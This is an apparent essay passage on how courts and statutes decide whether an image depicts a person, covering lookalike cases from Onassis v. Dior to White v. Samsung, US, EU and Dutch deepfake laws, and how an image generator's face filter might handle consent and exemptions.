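The company could close that gap by letting her use only pictures she takes in a live session with its own app. The generator would then work from images known to be hers, so the result would be derived from her face, not the star's. This is a much better solution, but it works only if the app can detect a fake camera feed. Grother describes how such checks can be deceived by holding a picture up to the camera or by feeding false images directly into the software. Pictures of faces are easy to get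 from social media, and pictures of film stars are even easier to get. The filter could not distinguish an impostor with a good enough video of the star from an honest lookalike.

A consent record helps when someone else wants to make the picture. If a theatre company generates a poster of Marta, a record could show that she agreed and which photographs she supplied. But an advertiser who wanted the star's face without paying for it could hire Marta and get a genuine record. That record would be good evidence that the picture was derived from Marta's photographs with her permission, but it wouldn't show whom the public will recognise.

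Records can also fail in the other direction if the company finds them by matching faces. Suppose one identical twin is a member of parliament and the other is a potter who lets anyone generate pictures of her. A filter that looks up the potter's permission by her face will also match the politician's face, and may release pictures of a woman who never agreed. If it follows the politician's refusal instead, it overrides the potter's permission. Fame doesn't settle this case, because neither sister has a better claim to the face. The company needs to attach permission to particular source pictures rather than to a face.

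With an exemption, the filter would ignore matches between pictures from Marta's account and that one star, but still check her pictures against everyone else on the list. The company could limit the exemption to pictures from her live sessions and keep its bans on sexual images and false endorsements. Marta could then make her invitation, and a stranger who got her password would gain little from it.

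The exemption still puts work on the wrong person, because Marta has to find out why the filter refused her, learn that an exemption exists and hand over her identity document, all because she looks like someone else. People in groups with high false match rates would have to do this more often, unless the company first reduced the differences between groups. The company would also collect identity documents from perhaps a million people who never asked it to protect their likeness. It could delete each document and selfie after the check and keep only a note on the account, which would be enough to stop the filter from rejecting Marta again.

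## Recognisable: what courts and statutes require of a likeness

In 1983, a secretary named Barbara Reynolds, who looked remarkably like President Kennedy's widow, Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, posed for a Christian Dior advertisement. Her role was much like Marta's with the bottle of perfume. Onassis sued, and a New York judge, Edward Greenfield, had to decide whether a photograph of Reynolds could also be a picture of Onassis.

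### Hired doubles in New York

*Onassis v. Christian Dior* (Greenfield, 1984) describes a series of 16 Dior advertisements about a fashionable fictional trio called the Diors. The guests at their wedding included a real actress, a real model and a real television personality. The advertisers also wanted Onassis, but she never let anyone use her name or picture to sell products, so they asked an agency, Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes, for someone who could pass for her. The lookalike, Reynolds, appeared behind the real celebrities with suitable hair, make-up and accessories, and the text called the wedding "legendary".

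New York's privacy law forbids advertisers to use a living person's "name, portrait or picture" without written consent. The defendants argued that the law, read strictly, did not cover a picture of somebody else. Greenfield answered that a photograph may show only the person in front of the camera, but that "portrait or picture" is a wider term. Earlier courts had applied it to a drawing of a naked boxer with Muhammad Ali's features and to a shop mannequin for which the claimant had modelled. In about 1913, New York's highest court had applied it to a film in which an actor played a ship's radio operator who had become a hero.

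Under the test Greenfield took from the film case, a picture of one person counts as a picture of another if its makers intended it to convey that idea and it did. The test depends on the overall impression, so small differences between the faces don't matter.

A chance resemblance would fail this test because nobody intended it. In the Dior case, the intention was easy to prove because the advertisers had asked for an Onassis double. Their request served the same purpose as a prompt containing a celebrity's name. The picture used no photograph of Onassis, but it still derived from her through that request, and checking the request would have caught it.

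The advertisement also included a model who resembled Charles de Gaulle, but only part of his nose and chin were in the frame, and Greenfield thought viewers would not readily recognise him. This did not affect the outcome, because de Gaulle was dead and the law covered only the living, but it shows how an intended likeness can fail the second half of the test.

Reynolds objected that nobody could stop her from using her own face. Greenfield replied that courts already stop people from trading under their own names when this would confuse customers, and that he could limit the use of a face in the same way. He barred Reynolds only from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements. She could still use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays. A similar order would stop Marta's perfume advertisement if she styled herself as the star, but it would not affect her pirate invitation.

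A year later, Woody Allen brought a similar case, Allen v. National Video, in a federal court in New York. A video rental chain had advertised with a photograph of Phil Boroff, another of Ron Smith's lookalikes, at a shop counter with tapes of Allen's films. Judge Constance Baker Motley was less sure than Greenfield that such a photograph was the celebrity's "portrait or picture". She thought a jury might decide that it showed a man who looked like Allen, and the privacy law did not cover a photograph that merely reminded people of him.

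Motley ruled for Allen anyway, under a federal law against false endorsement. The test was whether consumers were likely to be confused about Allen's involvement with the product. Her order let Boroff keep working as a lookalike in advertisements, provided they made it clear that he was one.

A clear label can defeat a claim based on confusion, but it is much less useful against a claim based on recognition, because people can read that the man in a picture is not Woody Allen and still recognise Allen in it.

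### Verstappen's double

The Dutch Supreme Court distinguished recognising a person in a lookalike from mistaking the lookalike for that person, in a case where hardly any viewer could have been fooled. In September 2016, the supermarket chain Jumbo launched a television advertisement in which the racing driver Max Verstappen delivered groceries in his Formula 1 car. The next morning, the online supermarket Picnic posted a 32-second film on Facebook titled, in translation, "If you're on time, you don't have to race". In it, a lookalike in Verstappen's racing outfit and cap walked past a Jumbo van and delivered groceries in a small electric Picnic van.

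Verstappen's representatives complained the same day, and Picnic took the film down the next day. By then, according to the law firm AKD's *Supreme Court on Max Verstappen's portrait rights* (2022), the film had 100,000 views on Picnic's page and copies were spreading on sites Picnic did not control.

Under Article 21 of the Dutch Copyright Act, a person can object to the publication of their portrait if they did not commission it and have a reasonable interest in stopping it. The claimant must first show that the image is a portrait of them, and the court then weighs their interest against the publisher's. Greenberg Traurig's *Under Dutch law, a lookalike in a commercial* explains that a celebrity's interest can be commercial, because someone who can earn money from their portrait need not let others profit from it without permission.

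The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Verstappen. It found that the lookalike had all the characteristic features of his portrait, including the cap, outfit, hair colour, silhouette and posture. It did not accept that the film was a parody, and awarded him €150,000, its estimate of what Picnic would reasonably have had to pay him to appear.

In 2020, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this decision. The lookalike's features were similar to Verstappen's but not identical, and the van was nothing like a racing car, so viewers would realise they were watching a parody with someone else in it. In the court's view, an imitation is not a portrait if there is no reasonable doubt that it shows another person, even when its makers want viewers to think of the celebrity. The court also found that Verstappen had lost nothing, since Jumbo had renewed his contract soon afterwards.

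The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in April 2022. Visser (2022), in *Verstappen/Picnic*, a law professor's commentary, reprints its reasoning. A portrait is an image, made by any method, of a person whom viewers can recognise in it. An image of a lookalike can be a portrait of the person he resembles if it meets two conditions:

1. Viewers can recognise that person in the image.
2. Added circumstances have made recognition more likely. Examples are the lookalike's make-up and clothing, other things in the image, and the context in which somebody publishes it.

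The court explained that, without the second condition, any image of a person who happened to look like somebody else would automatically be a portrait of that other person.

On the appeal court's own findings, Picnic's film met both conditions. It made no difference that viewers could tell the man was not Verstappen, or that the film was a parody. Parody could matter only at the second step, when a court weighs the two sides' interests. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeal in The Hague for that step. The Hague court does not appear to have published a decision since, so whether Verstappen could have stopped the film remains unresolved. In February 2026, Hugenholtz's *Een naburig deepfake-recht. Echt?* still cited the test for a portrait as the law on lookalikes.

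### Applying the Dutch rule

Under this rule, an ordinary photograph that Marta publishes of herself is not the star's portrait, even if viewers recognise the star in it, because she has added nothing to encourage them to. If she copies the star's hairstyle and best-known dress for the perfume advertisement, that picture is the star's portrait. Her pirate picture is not, unless the star is famous for playing a pirate.

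That exception is awkward because added circumstances can also arise by chance. Suppose the film star that the man at the bar resembles is best known for playing a spy in a dinner jacket. The jacket and the bar make viewers more likely to think of the star, even though the user wanted only a well-dressed man having a drink. Visser sums up the ruling as covering a deliberate lookalike, but neither of the court's conditions mentions intention. Read literally, they would make this picture a portrait of the star, although the court added the second condition to protect people from the effects of coincidence. Greenfield's test would avoid this result because it requires the makers to have intended the likeness.

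The two conditions also overlap. If viewers recognise Verstappen only because of the cap, it is unclear whether the cap can satisfy both conditions. Visser thinks the definition is now very broad. He writes that if he wore a Red Bull cap and sat behind the wheel of a car, a picture of him would be a portrait of Verstappen, and that a child's stick figure labelled "MAX" could be one too.

The stick figure example follows from a 2003 ruling that other things in an image can make a person recognisable. The example of the professor in the cap is more doubtful, because the Supreme Court spoke of circumstances that increase the possibility of recognition, which suggests that the lookalike must already resemble the celebrity to some extent. The court did not say how much, and did not need to, because the appeal court had found that Picnic's actor resembled Verstappen.

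A company could test the two conditions separately by showing some viewers only the face and others the whole picture. If, to use invented figures, 30% name the star from the face and 80% from the whole picture, the setting has strengthened a likeness that was already there. If nobody names him from the face but 60% do from the whole picture, viewers recognise him only because of the setting. A face-recognition filter can't make this comparison, because it scores only the cropped face.

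The court did not have to decide how to treat generated faces. The second condition protects real people, such as Marta, who can't help looking like someone else. The man at the bar does not exist, so there is no one whose freedom to use his own face needs protecting. A court could therefore apply the general definition, under which any image is a portrait if viewers can recognise someone in it. The image would then be a portrait of the star even if the man wore a plain shirt and stood against a white wall.

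A court could also keep the second condition, reasoning that the user is no more to blame for a coincidence than Marta is. This seems fairer to the user, who may not know who the star is. It is worse for the star, since a very realistic generated face can mislead people without a costume. Realism is a stronger reason for extra protection than the absence of a human double. Visser similarly argues that stricter rules for deepfakes are defensible because digital manipulation creates a much greater danger of real confusion than make-up does.

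### Whether a joke can sell groceries

Dutch lawyers had already disagreed about how to weigh the interests, the question left to the court in The Hague. Advocate General Hartlief, who advised the Supreme Court on the case, agreed that the film contained a portrait of Verstappen but thought its humour should usually outweigh his objection. Hartlief argued that because Dutch law lets a parodist override copyright, a full intellectual property right, it would be odd if the weaker right in a portrait always withstood a parody. He also thought that parodies seldom compete with the person they mock, because celebrities don't usually earn money by imitating themselves.

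Hartlief would ban an image mainly where the public might think the celebrity endorsed the product. Confusion would then be a reason for banning the image, even though it plays no part in deciding whether the image is a portrait.

Paul Geerts disagreed in IE-Forum's *De belangenafweging van A-G Hartlief in de Verstappen/Picnic-zaak*. He accepted that advertising is a form of free expression, but noted that the European Court of Human Rights gives particular weight to whether a publication contributes to a debate of general interest. He thought Picnic's film did not. He also relied on an earlier Dutch ruling on photographs of the footballer Johan Cruyff, which treated an offer of reasonable payment as an important factor in commercial cases. Picnic had used Verstappen's fame without making such an offer.

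Geerts's best argument is that a sponsor like Jumbo pays partly for exclusivity, so that its rivals can't use the same star. If any rival can hire a double and add a joke, the star can no longer promise this, and later sponsors may pay less. The appeal court found that Jumbo renewed the contract, which suggests that a single film did little damage, but the loss could still come later and from other sponsors. Hartlief's view therefore looks more persuasive for one short-lived joke than for a long campaign, in which the joke may become an excuse for using a celebrity without paying.

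### Too generic, or too small a part

Other claimants have failed because viewers could not identify them, or because the work was protected even if viewers could.

In Lohan v. Take-Two (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan sued over a character called Lacey Jonas in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and over artwork that included a blonde woman in a bikini taking a selfie. New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" under the state's privacy law, but dismissed the claim because the pictures showed a generic young woman at the beach with no features that identified her as Lohan.

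The result follows from an older principle that an advertisement must show a clear likeness of the claimant, recognisable from the advertisement itself. vLex's *Negri v. Schering Corporation* cites an earlier ruling to this effect. The drug company in that case had used a still of Pola Negri from a 1920s film, with a speech balloon promoting an antihistamine. The company said that the picture did not show her as she looked in 1969. According to Greenfield, the court answered that a recognisable likeness was enough. The picture was still recognisably of Negri even though she no longer looked like it, whereas Lohan was complaining about a type of person that many women resemble.

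A Dutch dispute over a game character had the opposite outcome. The footballer Edgar Davids, famous for his dreadlocks and protective goggles, objected to Striker Lucian, a character in League of Legends who had both and wore a football kit. A case note in *AMI 2018/3-4* (2018), a Dutch law journal, discusses which elements tied the character to Davids and how a court should relate his damages to the game company's revenue and profit. Many people have dreadlocks or wear a football kit, but very few combine both with protective goggles.

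This way of narrowing the field matters for prompts that describe someone without naming them. "Young blonde woman at the beach" describes millions of people. Testers gave image generators a more detailed description of Daniel Craig, but a New York court would still treat a picture as his likeness only if he were recognisable in it.

The California case of Hara v. Netflix was decided on different grounds. A drag queen who performs as Vicky Vox sued over the animated series *Q-Force*, claiming that one scene depicted her among five drag queens holding a union meeting in a West Hollywood bar. Ball, Culp and Beldham explain in *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* that Netflix asked the court to strike out the claim under a California procedure for lawsuits aimed at protected speech. The trial judge refused, but in March 2026 an appeal court ordered him to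 grant the request.

The appeal court decided the case by asking whether Vox's likeness was one of the raw materials of the work or "the sum and substance" of it, so it did not need to find that the character failed to resemble her. It held that her likeness was a raw material because the character was on screen for less than a minute in one of ten episodes, appeared in a teaser trailer, and helped to make the bar seem real. The court added that even if this had been a close call, the series' value did not come mainly from Vox's fame.

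Ball and colleagues think the reasoning will help makers of video games, whose worlds contain hundreds of minor characters that they compare to furniture. This seems right for a passer-by in a large game, but it does not protect most pictures people make with an image generator. In a portrait of one man at a bar, his face is nearly the whole work. If viewers recognise a star in him, the user can't easily describe that likeness as one raw material among many. The same face among 200 others in a crowd scene would be easier to defend.

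Lohan's claim failed because the likeness was not recognisable, so a closer one could have won her that point, though it would not have helped Vox much. A filter that blocked every recognisable face would stop both the Picnic film, which a Dutch court may or may not forbid, and the scene in *Q-Force*, which a California court has allowed.

### Deception in Britain

English law has no equivalent of the Dutch portrait right. A celebrity who objects to an advertisement usually has to sue for passing off, a claim that traders developed to stop rivals from selling goods as theirs. The claimant must prove that they have goodwill, that the defendant misrepresented something to the public, and that this caused or was likely to cause damage.

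The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002. A radio station had altered a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be holding a radio with the station's name on it. In 2015, the singer Rihanna won against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with a genuine photograph of her. She was recognisable, but that alone was not enough for her to win. The court stressed that celebrities have no general right to control the use of their image, and ruled for her because many buyers would have thought she had approved the shirt.

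Recognition therefore matters in England mainly as a step towards deception. Picnic would have had a good defence under English law, because viewers could tell that Verstappen was not in the film and were unlikely to think he had endorsed a joke at his own sponsor's expense. Onassis would have had stronger evidence of deception, since Dior had placed her double among real celebrities. But she might have struggled to prove goodwill in endorsements, because she had refused to make any.

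Sexual images are an exception. By early 2026, making a sexually explicit deepfake without the subject's consent had become a criminal offence in the United Kingdom, according to Hugenholtz's editorial *Deepfakes* (2026). The victim does not have to own a brand or show that customers were misled.

This helps explain the actors' open letter of November 2026. The personality right they asked for would let an actor object to a generated performance even if it was clearly labelled and deceived nobody. But Parliament would have to define when a performance is the actor's. If it wrote only "likeness" into the law, British courts would have to answer the questions about doubles, costumes and coincidence that Dutch and American courts have already faced.

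### What the statutes say

Legislators have begun to write definitions specifically for generated images. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a growing number of US state laws against AI content that replicates a person's identity, likeness or voice. The table compares several important laws and bills and shows what relation each requires between the image and the person.

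| Law or bill | Status | What it covers | Relation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | In force since 1903, with later changes | A person's name, portrait or picture in advertising or trade | Recognisability |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | In force | Knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to sell things | Recognisability; derivation too for a photograph |
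| New York's synthetic performer law | Signed in December 2025, in effect since June 2026 | AI-generated performers in advertisements who are not recognisable as any real performer | Recognisability, in reverse |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Law since May 2025 | Intimate images of an identifiable person, including fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones | Recognisability, plus realism for fakes |
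| NO FAKES bill (US) | Before Congress in early 2026 | Highly realistic replicas that are readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness | Recognisability, plus realism |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(60) | In force; disclosure duty since August 2026 | AI content that resembles existing people, among other things, and would falsely appear authentic | Resemblance, plus deception |
| Denmark's likeness bill | Proposed; not yet law in early 2026 | Realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics | Recognisability; "imitation" may also imply derivation |

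None of these laws sets a similarity score or says which recognition model to use. Most depend on whether someone could identify the person, but they differ on who that someone is. Under section 3344, a person is identifiable in a photograph if a viewer can reasonably determine with the naked eye that the person shown is the one complaining. Under the Take It Down Act, whether a fake looks authentic depends on how a reasonable person would see it. A judge applying either test can consider the whole picture and doesn't need a face template.

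Section 3344 also requires that the use be knowing. A user who has never heard of the film star does not knowingly use his likeness, at least until somebody points out the resemblance. If the user then puts the picture in an advertisement, that use is knowing. New York's law has no such requirement for an injunction or ordinary damages, though a jury can award extra damages against someone who acted knowingly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law* shows that the legislature has since added voice to section 51, which in 1984 covered only names and pictures.

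The laws differ more on how realistic an image must be. The cartoon minister with the enormous eyebrows could count as a "portrait or picture" in New York, where Greenfield noted that the words include caricatures. The Dutch definition covers images made by any method. But the NO FAKES bill doesn't cover the cartoon, because it is not highly realistic, and neither does the EU's definition, because nobody would think it authentic. A company that operates in all these places therefore can't use the cartoon's likeness to the minister alone to decide whether to block it.

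The EU's definition is the only one in the table that refers simply to resemblance. Read literally, it covers almost any realistic portrait, because nearly every invented face resembles some living person. It does not require that anyone recognise that person or that the picture be derived from them. A generated stock image of an invented dentist could count as a deepfake of a real dentist unknown to both its maker and its viewers.

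Courts will probably read the words more narrowly, but even a broad reading would do little harm. The Act generally requires someone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, but does not make them remove it or pay the person it resembles. The definition would be too loose for a law that required blocking.

New York's synthetic performer law requires advertisers to disclose an AI-generated performer only if viewers can't recognise it as any real performer. If they can, the advertiser has to consider the older privacy law, which requires written consent. An AI-generated performer who resembles a star by chance might fall outside both laws. Viewers recognise the star, so the double is not a "synthetic performer", and if a court follows Greenfield's test, it is not the star's portrait either, because nobody intended the likeness. But the Lohan decision depended on recognisability,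 so an advertiser would be unwise to rely on this gap.

Denmark's proposal would give everyone an exclusive right over deepfakes of themselves, lasting until 50 years after their death. A Dutch bill from October 2025 would do the same, but until 70 years after death. Hugenholtz thinks this is the wrong kind of right, because intellectual property rewards people for creating things and people don't create their faces. He also fears that a licensable right would encourage companies to buy up and sell deepfakes. The European Commission raised a similar objection to the Danish bill. The outcome of this debate would affect who controls a likeness and for how long, but either kind of right would still require deciding whether a picture imitates a particular person.

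These laws offer little protection when a picture disguises its source. If a games studio reworks the face in a stranger's holiday photograph until nobody could recognise her, she has no claim to a portrait under New York or Dutch law. Her better claim in Europe is under the GDPR, because the photograph that went into the generator was personal data. Hugenholtz makes this point about the source images for deepfakes, and adds that a finished image may fall outside the GDPR if it draws on so many people's pictures that nobody can reasonably identify any of them. The stranger could therefore have a claim about the studio's use of her photograph but none about the resulting character. The GDPR would not apply if a private individual did the same at home and never shared the result, since it exempts purely personal activities.

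## Evocation: identity without the face

In six cases between 1974 and 1997, US appeal courts ruled for celebrities who sued over advertisements and products that did not copy their faces. The public recognized the celebrities from details such as the paint on a car or a way of singing. Five of the cases arose in California, where section 3344 protects a fixed list of attributes, including a person's name, photograph and voice. The celebrities mostly did better under the common law, which has no such list because judges develop it case by case.

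### Markings, a catchphrase and two voices

Lothar Motschenbacher, a professional racing driver, decorated his cars so that fans could tell them from everyone else's. They were solid red with a narrow white pinstripe, and the white patch behind his number, 11, was oval instead of round like other drivers'. In 1970, the makers of Winston cigarettes used a stock photograph of a race in a television commercial. Motschenbacher was driving the car in the foreground, but his face was not visible. The advertisers changed his 11 to a 71, added a spoiler with "Winston" on it and gave the driver a speech balloon praising the cigarettes.

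The trial judge dismissed Motschenbacher's claim because the driver in the commercial was anonymous. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (Koelsch, 1974), the appeal court agreed that nobody could recognise the man, but held that the judge had overlooked the car. No other car had those markings, and several people who saw the commercial had recognised the car and inferred that Winston sponsored it. The false number might make identification harder, but did not rule it out. Koelsch contrasted this with an earlier case about a magazine photograph of a driver's overturned car. The photograph showed mainly the underside, with no markings and no sign of a driver, so nobody could identify the driver from it.

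Motschenbacher was in the photograph, but Johnny Carson sued over a product that did not picture him. Carson had hosted the American television programme *The Tonight Show* since 1962, and every night an announcer introduced him with "Here's Johnny". In 1976, Earl Braxton's new company began renting out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, with the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". Braxton admitted that he knew where the phrase came from.

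In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, Inc* (Brown, 1983), the appeal court accepted that customers were unlikely to think Carson had approved the toilets, but ruled for him under Michigan's right of publicity because Braxton had deliberately used his identity to sell them. Brown added that using a celebrity's name is neither necessary nor sufficient to appropriate their identity. A "J. William Carson Portable Toilet" would use a version of Carson's legal name but would not bring the television host to mind. The trial court then banned the company from using the phrase "Here's Johnny", according to the Sixth Circuit's *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, Inc* (1987).

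Cornelia Kennedy, who dissented in 1983, thought the phrase "Here's Johnny" was merely associated with Carson, who had neither invented it nor said it himself. She accepted the racing driver's claim because his combination of markings was so unusual that nobody was likely to reproduce it except by copying. Other people therefore had fair notice of what he could claim. They had no such notice with "Here's Johnny", which anyone might write without thinking of Carson. This is a good reason to protect people who use the phrase innocently, but Braxton did not use it innocently.

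The next two cases concerned voices. In 1985, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made 19 television commercials with popular songs of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers, failed to get them for ten of the songs and hired sound-alikes instead. When Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. The agency played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends later told her they had thought the voice in the commercial was Midler's.

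Section 3344 did not help Midler because, as *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (Noonan, 1988) explains, the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the common law protected her, because the agency had taken an attribute of her identity that was worth whatever she would have charged to sing. Noonan limited the ruling to deliberate imitations of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He distinguished Nancy Sinatra's failed claim over "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" because Sinatra was in effect claiming a song that the advertisers had licensed, while Midler claimed only her voice. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a jury awarded Midler $400,000 in 1989.

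Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, refused on principle to do commercials. An agency working for the snack company Frito-Lay modelled a radio commercial on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of sales patter. It hired Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The agency also recorded a version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's. Waits sued, and the jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. The appeal court upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever, 1992).

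The trial judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe that he was singing in the commercial. It was not enough that the commercial reminded listeners of Waits, or that they thought the singer sounded like him. Boochever thought this instruction kept the jury from punishing Frito-Lay for borrowing Waits's musical style, which anyone may do.

The advertisers' experts argued that recognising a voice depends partly on what listeners expect, and that a similar style makes a singer easier to recognise. Their argument is plausible, and it makes voice and style harder to separate than the instruction implies. A fan who hears comic sales patter over jazz may expect Waits before anyone starts to sing.

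### The robot in the evening gown

A week before the Waits ruling of August 5, 1992, another Ninth Circuit panel let Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which nobody could have mistaken the performer for her.

White was the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, a television game show in which she turned letters on a large board. Samsung ran a series of magazine ads that joked about its products still being in use in the twenty-first century. The ad for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, a long gown and large jewellery, turning a letter on what looked like the show's set. The caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. They had paid the other celebrities in the series, but White had not agreed to the ad and was not paid.

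The trial judge rejected all of White's claims without a trial. The appeal court considered them separately in *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (Goodwin, 1992) and rejected her claim under section 3344. The robot had mechanical features, unlike a mannequin moulded to her exact shape, and all three judges agreed that it was not her "likeness". The court did not decide how closely a caricature must resemble someone to count as a likeness.

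Her common-law claim faced a different obstacle, because a California court had described such a claim, in an earlier case about Clint Eastwood, as involving the use of someone's "name or likeness". Goodwin replied that the Eastwood court had said only that a claim "may be" made in that way. That case was about Eastwood's name and photographs, so the court had no reason to consider anything else. The wording came from a 1960 article by the legal scholar William Prosser, who had accepted that an impersonator might take someone's identity without using their name or likeness.

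Goodwin concluded that what matters is whether an advertiser has used someone's identity, and that the method is only evidence of this. If the law listed nine forbidden methods, a clever advertiser would look for a tenth. The most famous people would also be the first to go unprotected, because they are the easiest to evoke without a name, face or voice.

He then considered the robot's features together. Many women wear long gowns, blond hair and large jewellery, and some of them may turn letters on a game board, perhaps while playing Scrabble. But only White dressed like this and turned letters on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. To show that the reasoning was general, he imagined a bald robot with dark skin, dunking a basketball with its tongue out, in a red uniform with the number 23. Sports fans of the time would have known at once that it represented Michael Jordan.

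The court also sent White's federal claim of false endorsement to trial. Readers could see that the robot wasn't White, but they might still assume she had approved the advertisement, as the paid celebrities in the series had. In January 1994, a jury awarded her $403,000, according to *White v. Samsung Electronics America* (Braatz, 1994).

### Taking the cues away

Goodwin added the cues one by one until only White fitted them. Removing them from the finished advertisement better shows how much each contributes. The court had no survey of viewers, so the last column of this table contains guesses.

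| Removed | What is left | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| The caption | The robot in costume, turning a letter on the set | White |
| Wig, gown and jewellery | A bare metal robot turning a letter on the set | Probably White, since turning letters there was her job |
| The letter-turning pose | The robot in costume, standing on the set | Probably White |
| The show's set, replaced by a plain letter board | The robot in costume, turning a letter | Perhaps White, but also a Scrabble player in a gown |
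| The set and any board | A robot in a wig and gown | Nobody |
| Everything except the set | An empty stage | The programme, and perhaps anyone who appeared on it |

The set is clearly the most important cue. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought it was the only one that mattered. In his dissent, *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (Kozinski, 1993), he argued that nobody would think of White without the board, and that anyone standing beside it would evoke her, including a brunette, a man in women's clothes or a monkey in a wig and gown.

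Two of those three examples still include women's clothing, so the costume seems to matter. The show's male host, Pat Sajak, worked on the same set, and a monkey in a suit might well have made viewers think of him. The set identifies the programme, and the costume or the pose then identifies White. Removing one cue at a time hides this, because either the costume or the pose is enough to distinguish her from Sajak. Without both, a plain robot on the set could stand for either presenter.

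Arthur Alarcon, the judge on the original panel who dissented on the common-law claim, argued that Samsung had shown a robot doing White's job. Every cue in the advertisement belonged to that role, he wrote, and none was unique to White herself. He agreed that anyone who saw the robot would be reminded of her, but said that any other woman who took the job would remind viewers of White too.

The distinction is sound, and it exposes a weakness in the argument that White was "the only one". That was true because of who had the job in 1992, and would have become false if the producers had hired a second hostess. Motschenbacher's pinstripe was not part of his body either, but he had chosen it to mark his cars as his own, whereas White had not designed the set.

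Alarcon was less convincing about the earlier cases. He said each involved an advertisement that made the celebrity seem to be taking part. This is true of the racing driver and Midler, but the court that ruled for Carson had accepted that customers were unlikely to be confused.

### The case against a right not to be evoked

In March 1993, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Kozinski and two colleagues dissented. Their main argument has six steps:

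1. An intellectual property right forbids particular kinds of copying and leaves everything else for the public to use.
2. Samsung used none of the things that California protected, which were White's name, likeness, voice and signature.
3. It only reminded people of her, so a right that forbids the advertisement is a right against reminding people.
4. Apart from a celebrity's name, face and voice, the most reliable reminder is whatever the celebrity is famous for doing.
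5. The new right therefore gives celebrities control over roles and activities, and has no clear edge.
6. Other people need this material for their own work, and the new right lacks the exceptions that protect them under copyright law.

Kozinski illustrated the first step with the novel *Presumed Innocent*. Nobody else may publish copies of it, but anyone may write about a young prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if the story reminds readers of the original. To illustrate the fourth, he pointed out that a commercial with an astronaut stepping onto the moon would evoke Neil Armstrong, and that "Yellow Submarine" evokes the Beatles, whoever is singing.

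He gave two good examples of how the right lacked a clear limit. Of 54 press articles about the actor Christian Slater, 26 discussed his supposed similarity to Jack Nicholson, in features ranging from his eyebrows to his sneer. Slater had more in common with Nicholson than the robot had with White, so perhaps Nicholson could sue whenever Slater made a commercial. In the second example, an advertiser in Florida uses a character that happens to remind people in Reno, Nevada, of a local newsreader who lives in California. The advertiser might have to pay the newsreader despite never having heard of them.

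The second step is partly circular. California's statute did not cover the robot, but the Ninth Circuit had already protected Motschenbacher and Midler under the common law when the statute did not help them. Kozinski distinguished Motschenbacher's case because viewers thought the racing driver was actually in the commercial. If the common law requires viewers to believe that, White's claim fails, and so would Carson's if it had arisen in California.

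The two sides disagree mainly about the third step. Goodwin could say that Samsung did more than remind people of White, because it deliberately combined cues that together fitted only her. That would distinguish the ad from some of Kozinski's examples. Twelve men have walked on the moon, so an ordinary astronaut would not identify Armstrong, though the caption "one small step" might. Slater did not choose his eyebrows to resemble Nicholson's.

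But the ruling required neither uniqueness nor intention. The decisions in favour of Midler and Carson both referred to deliberate use, whereas Goodwin wrote that the only question was whether the advertiser had used the celebrity's identity. Alarcon also quoted the Eastwood court's statement that mistake is no defence at common law. If mistake is no defence, the Florida advertiser has no clear defence against the newsreader's claim, particularly if the character's catchphrase and bow tie fit nobody else in Reno.

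### How the majority answered, and what came later

The majority had already answered some of this in a 1992 footnote responding to Alarcon, who had warned that Gene Autry could have sued all the other singing cowboys and that Sylvester Stallone could sue actors who play working-class boxers. Goodwin replied that the ruling concerned only the use of celebrity to sell products. The First Amendment would defeat most claims against films and parodies, but it gives advertising less protection.

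He also presented Samsung with a dilemma. If the robot was a generic hostess, the advertisement infringed nobody's rights, but it was also less funny and less effective. If the joke needed White, Samsung was using her fame to sell video recorders. This is a strong argument that Samsung gained from her, but it doesn't show that she was entitled to stop the advertisement, since advertisers also gain from mentioning the moon landing or the New Year.

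Kozinski did not think advertising could be separated so neatly from everything else. A sketch on *Saturday Night Live* also uses celebrities to make money, by attracting viewers for the advertisers. He added that under the Supreme Court's test, a restriction on commercial speech must directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than it needs to. The majority had cited the case that set out this test but had not applied the test itself. He was correct about that, and applying it might have forced the majority to say where the right of publicity ended.

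One possible limit, based on the instruction in the Waits case, is to hold an advertiser liable only when people believe the celebrity is performing. Midler and Waits would still win under that rule, and advertisers could still use singing cowboys. White would lose her common-law claim, but she could still argue that readers thought she had endorsed the product. This would protect her against deception without giving her control over jokes about her job.

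In a law review article written soon after the case, Braatz largely agreed with the dissent. He thought the ruling had created liability for "mere evoking", that the right of publicity needed an exception for parody, and that federal copyright law should have overridden White's claim. But he thought Kozinski was wrong about which state's law applies. The Florida example depends on that question, because it assumes that a celebrity who lives in California can rely on California law wherever the advertisement appears. In Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association, a 1996 case about parody baseball cards, another federal appeals court sided with both dissents in White.

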